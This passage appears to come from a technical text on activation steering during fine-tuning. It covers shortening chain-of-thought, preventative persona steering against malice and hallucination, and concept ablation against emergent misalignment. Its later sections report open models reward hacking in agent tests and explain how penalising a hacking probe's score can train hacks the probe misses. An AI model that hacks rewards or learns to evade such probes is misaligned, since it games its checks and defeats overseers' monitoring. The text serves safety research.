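Steering can also supply the examples for supervised fine-tuning. *S3-CoT* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used steering to get shorter solutions from a model, then trained the same model on them. The method has four steps.

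1. Add a request for a long solution and a request for a short one to each of a set of GSM8K questions. Average the difference between the activations at the last token to get a direction for length.
2. Steer the model towards shorter solutions at three strengths, so that each problem has solutions of several lengths.
3. Keep the solutions with correct answers. Without an answer key, keep a problem only if its solutions of different lengths all reach the same answer.
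4. Fine-tune a LoRA on these solutions. Start with ones almost as long as the originals and gradually include shorter ones.

The third step gives the combined method an advantage over steering the model during use. Steering too strongly made the models repeat themselves, which users would see. In the combined method, the filter can remove failed solutions before training.

Checking for agreement worked well as a filter. In all four models tested, at least 99.7% of the retained samples had the right answer. However, the filter kept only 517 of 6,838 samples for Llama 3 8B, compared with more than 4,500 for each of the other models.

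The table shows averages over four maths tests, from GSM8K to AIME 2024, for the version that used an answer key.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.3% | 55.4% | 673 | 522 |
| Llama 3 8B | 37.5% | 40.0% | 755 | 564 |
| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 81.9% | 81.3% | 6,564 | 5,487 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking mode | 92.6% | 91.0% | 9,762 | 7,899 |

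The savings of 16% to 25% are modest. On MATH problems, the distilled Qwen model's solutions became 34% shorter, while Azizi and colleagues' vector shortened them by 61%. But the trained model needs no steering software.

LASER, which uses reinforcement learning with a length reward, also saved more tokens than S3-CoT. It cut the distilled model's average to 2,880 tokens, with an accuracy of 80.9%. LASER was trained on 40,000 problems, including competition maths, whereas Du and colleagues trained only on school problems. The gap was smaller on medical questions, where LASER used 1,164 tokens and S3-CoT used 1,427, with nearly the same accuracy.

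The main risk is making the reasoning too short. When Du and colleagues trained only on the shortest solutions, accuracy fell substantially, even though those solutions had passed the filter. A model can learn a habit from short, correct solutions to easy problems that fails on harder ones. Qwen3-4B's accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 82.2% to 76.7%, or five fewer correct answers out of 90. The difference is small, but it fits Vitenko's finding that steering towards shorter reasoning does the most damage on hard problems.

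### Adding an unwanted trait during training

Useful training text can teach a model bad habits. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed a remedy called preventative steering. Developers add a persona vector for the unwanted trait to the model's activations during training, then remove it before deployment. The vector is the difference between the model's mean activations on responses that show the trait and on responses that show its opposite.

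The usual explanation, given in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), is that the weights don't have to move the activations toward the trait to fit the text if the vector already does.

Suppose the training text requires 3 units of a trait, the weights produce w units and the vector adds v. If the training loss is (w + v − 3)², training moves w towards 3 − v.

| Vector during training | Trait produced by the weights after training |
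|---|---|
| 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 |
| 5 | −2 |

In the last row, the vector adds more of the trait than the text requires, so training changes the weights to reduce the trait. That change remains after the developer removes the vector.

Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (*Shifting the Gradient*, 2026) found such a reversal in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They fine-tuned it on malicious answers and measured the cosine between the persona vector and the direction in which training would push the activations. A cosine is positive when two vectors point in broadly the same direction and negative when they point in broadly opposite ones. The average was 0.012 without the vector and −0.021 with it. Both values are small, as is common in spaces with thousands of dimensions, but the change of sign means that training with the vector pushed against the trait.

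The model scored 91.7 out of 100 for malice after ordinary fine-tuning and 33.3 with preventative steering. A random vector of the same length gave almost no protection. Forcing the push to point away from malice, without adding any vector, reduced the score after one pass through the data from 90.0 to 0.5.

But the reversal is only part of the explanation. When Grant and colleagues removed this part of the push during preventative steering, the malice score rose from 23.6 to 43.2, still well below the score without any protection. The vector must also work in a way the toy example leaves out.

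### Learning facts without learning to make things up

In *follow up experiments on preventative steering* (2025), Runjin Chen and Andy Arditi tested the method on a practical task, teaching Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 facts about events after its training data ended. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its accuracy on these facts from 6% to 93%, but also made it invent answers to other questions more often.

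Both preventative steering and steering after training could bring hallucination back to its original level, but the model answered 79% of the questions about new facts correctly with preventative steering and only 37% with steering after training. One likely reason is that the model represents newly learned facts much like made-up ones, so a vector that suppresses made-up facts during use also suppresses some of what the model has just learned.

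Preventative steering can also block learning that developers want. Grant and colleagues rewrote the malicious answers in capital letters and trained the model on them. Preventative steering reduced the share of the model's writing in capitals from 99% to 51%. Stronger steering prevented nearly all the malicious behavior but also stopped the model from learning to write in capitals.

Preventative steering works better for some traits and models than for others. For hallucination, the same steering strength lowered the Qwen model's score only from 99.3 to 86.0. Inoculation prompting is the text version of the idea, in which the training prompt asks for the unwanted trait and developers remove that request after training. In Llama-3.1-8B, the malice score was 55.8 with preventative steering but 0.9 with inoculation prompting.

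In the original Qwen experiment, the two methods protected the model about equally well, but steering was much better at removing malice the model already had. Compared with further training without protection, steering lowered the malice score by 61 points, while inoculation with a set of three prompts lowered it by less than 1 point. Inoculation with one fixed prompt worked somewhat better, but still much less well than steering.

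### Side effects on refusals

Chen and Arditi checked general ability with MMLU and found little change. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, also measured how often the trained models fulfilled harmful requests. The table shows their results for models trained on text that encourages hallucination, with and without a hallucination vector.

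| Model | Harmful requests fulfilled, no vector | Harmful requests fulfilled, with vector | Hallucination score, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61% | 22% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72% | 4% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91% | 6% | 70% |

Without the vector, hallucination was above 96% in all three models. The vector therefore reduced compliance with harmful requests far more than it reduced hallucination, the behaviour it was named after. Part of the drop in compliance probably came from restoring refusals that the hallucination text itself seems to have weakened.

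The side effects can also make a model less safe. Steering Qwen2.5-14B with a vector for sycophancy left its compliance at 48% on this test, called HarmBench, but raised it from 42% to 59% on the unsafe requests in another. MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 points across steering strengths, so a developer who checked only general ability would have missed all of these effects. Tang and colleagues ran each setting once, so small differences could be chance, but a fall from 91% to 6% is unlikely to be.

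### Removing a direction during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes an unwanted direction during training instead of adding it. For a direction u of length 1, each activation x becomes

x′ = x − (u · x)u

If u is (1, 0) and x is (3, 2), the result is (0, 2). Later layers receive 0 in the first position whatever the earlier layers put there. Changing the value from the earlier layers cannot improve the model's predictions, so the training signal does not push the weights to change it. Developers can remove one direction or several at once, and they stop doing so when training ends.

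The method was a response to emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes it misbehave in unrelated conversations. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), concept ablation reduced this misbehaviour about tenfold in two models, with 24 and 32 billion parameters. But researchers first have to find the right directions to ablate. If they use a sparse autoencoder for this, they have to train one for each model and interpret its features by hand.

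A later comparison was less favourable. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan et al., 2026) tested several methods in nine setups where the training text taught both a wanted and an unwanted trait. In one setup, the training answers gave reckless advice about extreme sports in French, and the aim was for the model to learn to answer in French without becoming broadly misaligned. This is a fair test because a method cannot succeed just by preventing the model from learning.

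On average, preventative steering and inoculation prompting achieved better trade-offs than concept ablation between keeping the wanted trait and suppressing the unwanted one. The uncertainty was large and the ranking varied between setups, so concept ablation could still suit a particular task.

In their own method, Riché and colleagues train one LoRA to produce the unwanted trait, then freeze it and leave it attached while a second LoRA learns from the mixed text. Afterward they discard the first LoRA. This method worked well in all three setups where a prompt could not bring out the unwanted trait, while preventative steering worked well in two of them. Across the methods, stronger suppression of the unwanted trait often came with weaker learning of the wanted one.

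Changing the training text may be enough. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) compared five protections, including preventative steering and inoculation prompting. The best results overall came from mixing in examples from a general instruction dataset, chosen by how much their perplexity differed between an aligned model and a misaligned one.

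### Finding bad training data with a probe

Activations can also help developers decide what a model should learn from. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports reward hacking in 50% to 96% of rollouts from three leading open models on three tests of AI agents. These figures cover a wide range of behaviour, including copying a remembered solution and reasoning about hidden tests, which are less alarming than breaking into a grader.

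Goodfire took a difference of means from simple invented coding examples and found a direction that was active when models hacked. To see what it represented, Goodfire looked for ordinary web text that activated it strongly. One passage was about manufacturers designing computers to be fast only when someone runs a speed test. Goodfire then built probes to detect this signal, and the probes caught some hacking that language models missed when reading the chain of thought.

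A developer can also use such a probe to find faults in the training tasks. If a coding task has a broken test that no correct program can pass, only hacks earn a reward, so the probe will keep detecting hacks on that task. The developer can then pause training and fix the test. Goodfire suggests both uses, but describes preventing models from learning to hack as ongoing research.

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) used activations to inspect data before training. They studied Dolci, a public dataset that pairs preferred responses with rejected ones. They compared which sparse autoencoder features were active in the preferred and rejected responses, and used the differences to predict what Llama-3.1-8B would do more often after training. For broad groups of features, the predictions explained about 90% of the variation in the actual changes. They also found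 examples that rewarded compliance with unsafe requests, and training on the dataset made the model refuse less.

### Rewarding a low probe score

It is tempting to put the probe directly into the reward. If r is the ordinary reward, s the probe's score for hacking and λ the size of the penalty, the new reward is

r′ = r − λs

The table uses a λ of 2.

| Rollout | Ordinary reward | Probe score | New reward |
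|---|---|---|---|
| Hack that the probe detects | 1 | 0.9 | −0.8 |
| Hack that the probe misses | 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Honest failure | 0 | 0.1 | −0.2 |

The penalty lowers the reward for the detected hack, but the missed hack now gets the highest reward. Training can therefore favour hacking that the probe doesn't detect, which is a form of obfuscation. Discarding every rollout the probe flags doesn't fully solve the problem either, because the missed hack still earns 1 while the honest failure earns 0. Repairing the test removes the reward for both hacks, including the one the probe missed.

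Scores from activations can still be useful in a reward. Bhalla and colleagues used them this way to counteract the unsafe examples in the Dolci dataset, and compared this with filtering the data and with steering during training. In four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, only changing the reward fairly consistently made the models refuse more harmful requests without also refusing more harmless ones. Filtering can keep a model from learning something in a dataset, but a reward can also strengthen a behaviour that the model would barely learn from the data.

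However, these models trained on a fixed set of responses, so they could not try new ways of getting a good score. Obfuscation is a greater danger in reinforcement learning, where models can do this.

The scores were also less specific than their labels. When Bhalla and colleagues tried to reduce one formatting habit, such as bold text, others, such as emoji and tables, often declined too. Sparse autoencoder features were more selective but had a weaker effect on the intended habit.

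They also tried to teach the model to refuse more by adding a refusal vector while it trained on preferred responses. Afterwards, the same vector had less effect on the model, probably because some preferred responses complied with harmful requests, so the model could fit them better by counteracting the vector. Adding the vector while the model processed the rejected responses worked better.

### Steering while the model reasons

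Steering and written reasoning can also work against each other. In *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026), steering with a vector changed a reasoning model's final decision in 39% of cases when the written reasoning was held fixed, and in 94% when the model rewrote its reasoning under steering.

The fixed reasoning had led to the original decision, and the model could still attend to it while the vector steered the model toward a different one. When the model reasoned again under steering, the new text could support the new decision. Developers who test a vector on reasoning the model has already written may therefore underestimate its effect in use. If they want to change a decision, they should probably apply the vector while the model reasons, not only when it gives its answer.

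The new text also continues to influence later tokens after the steering stops, which may be how Zhu and Zhu's brief steering affected answers much later in the response. Later tokens can also attend to the changed activation of the prompt's last token, and Zhu and Zhu's experiments don't show how much each effect contributes.
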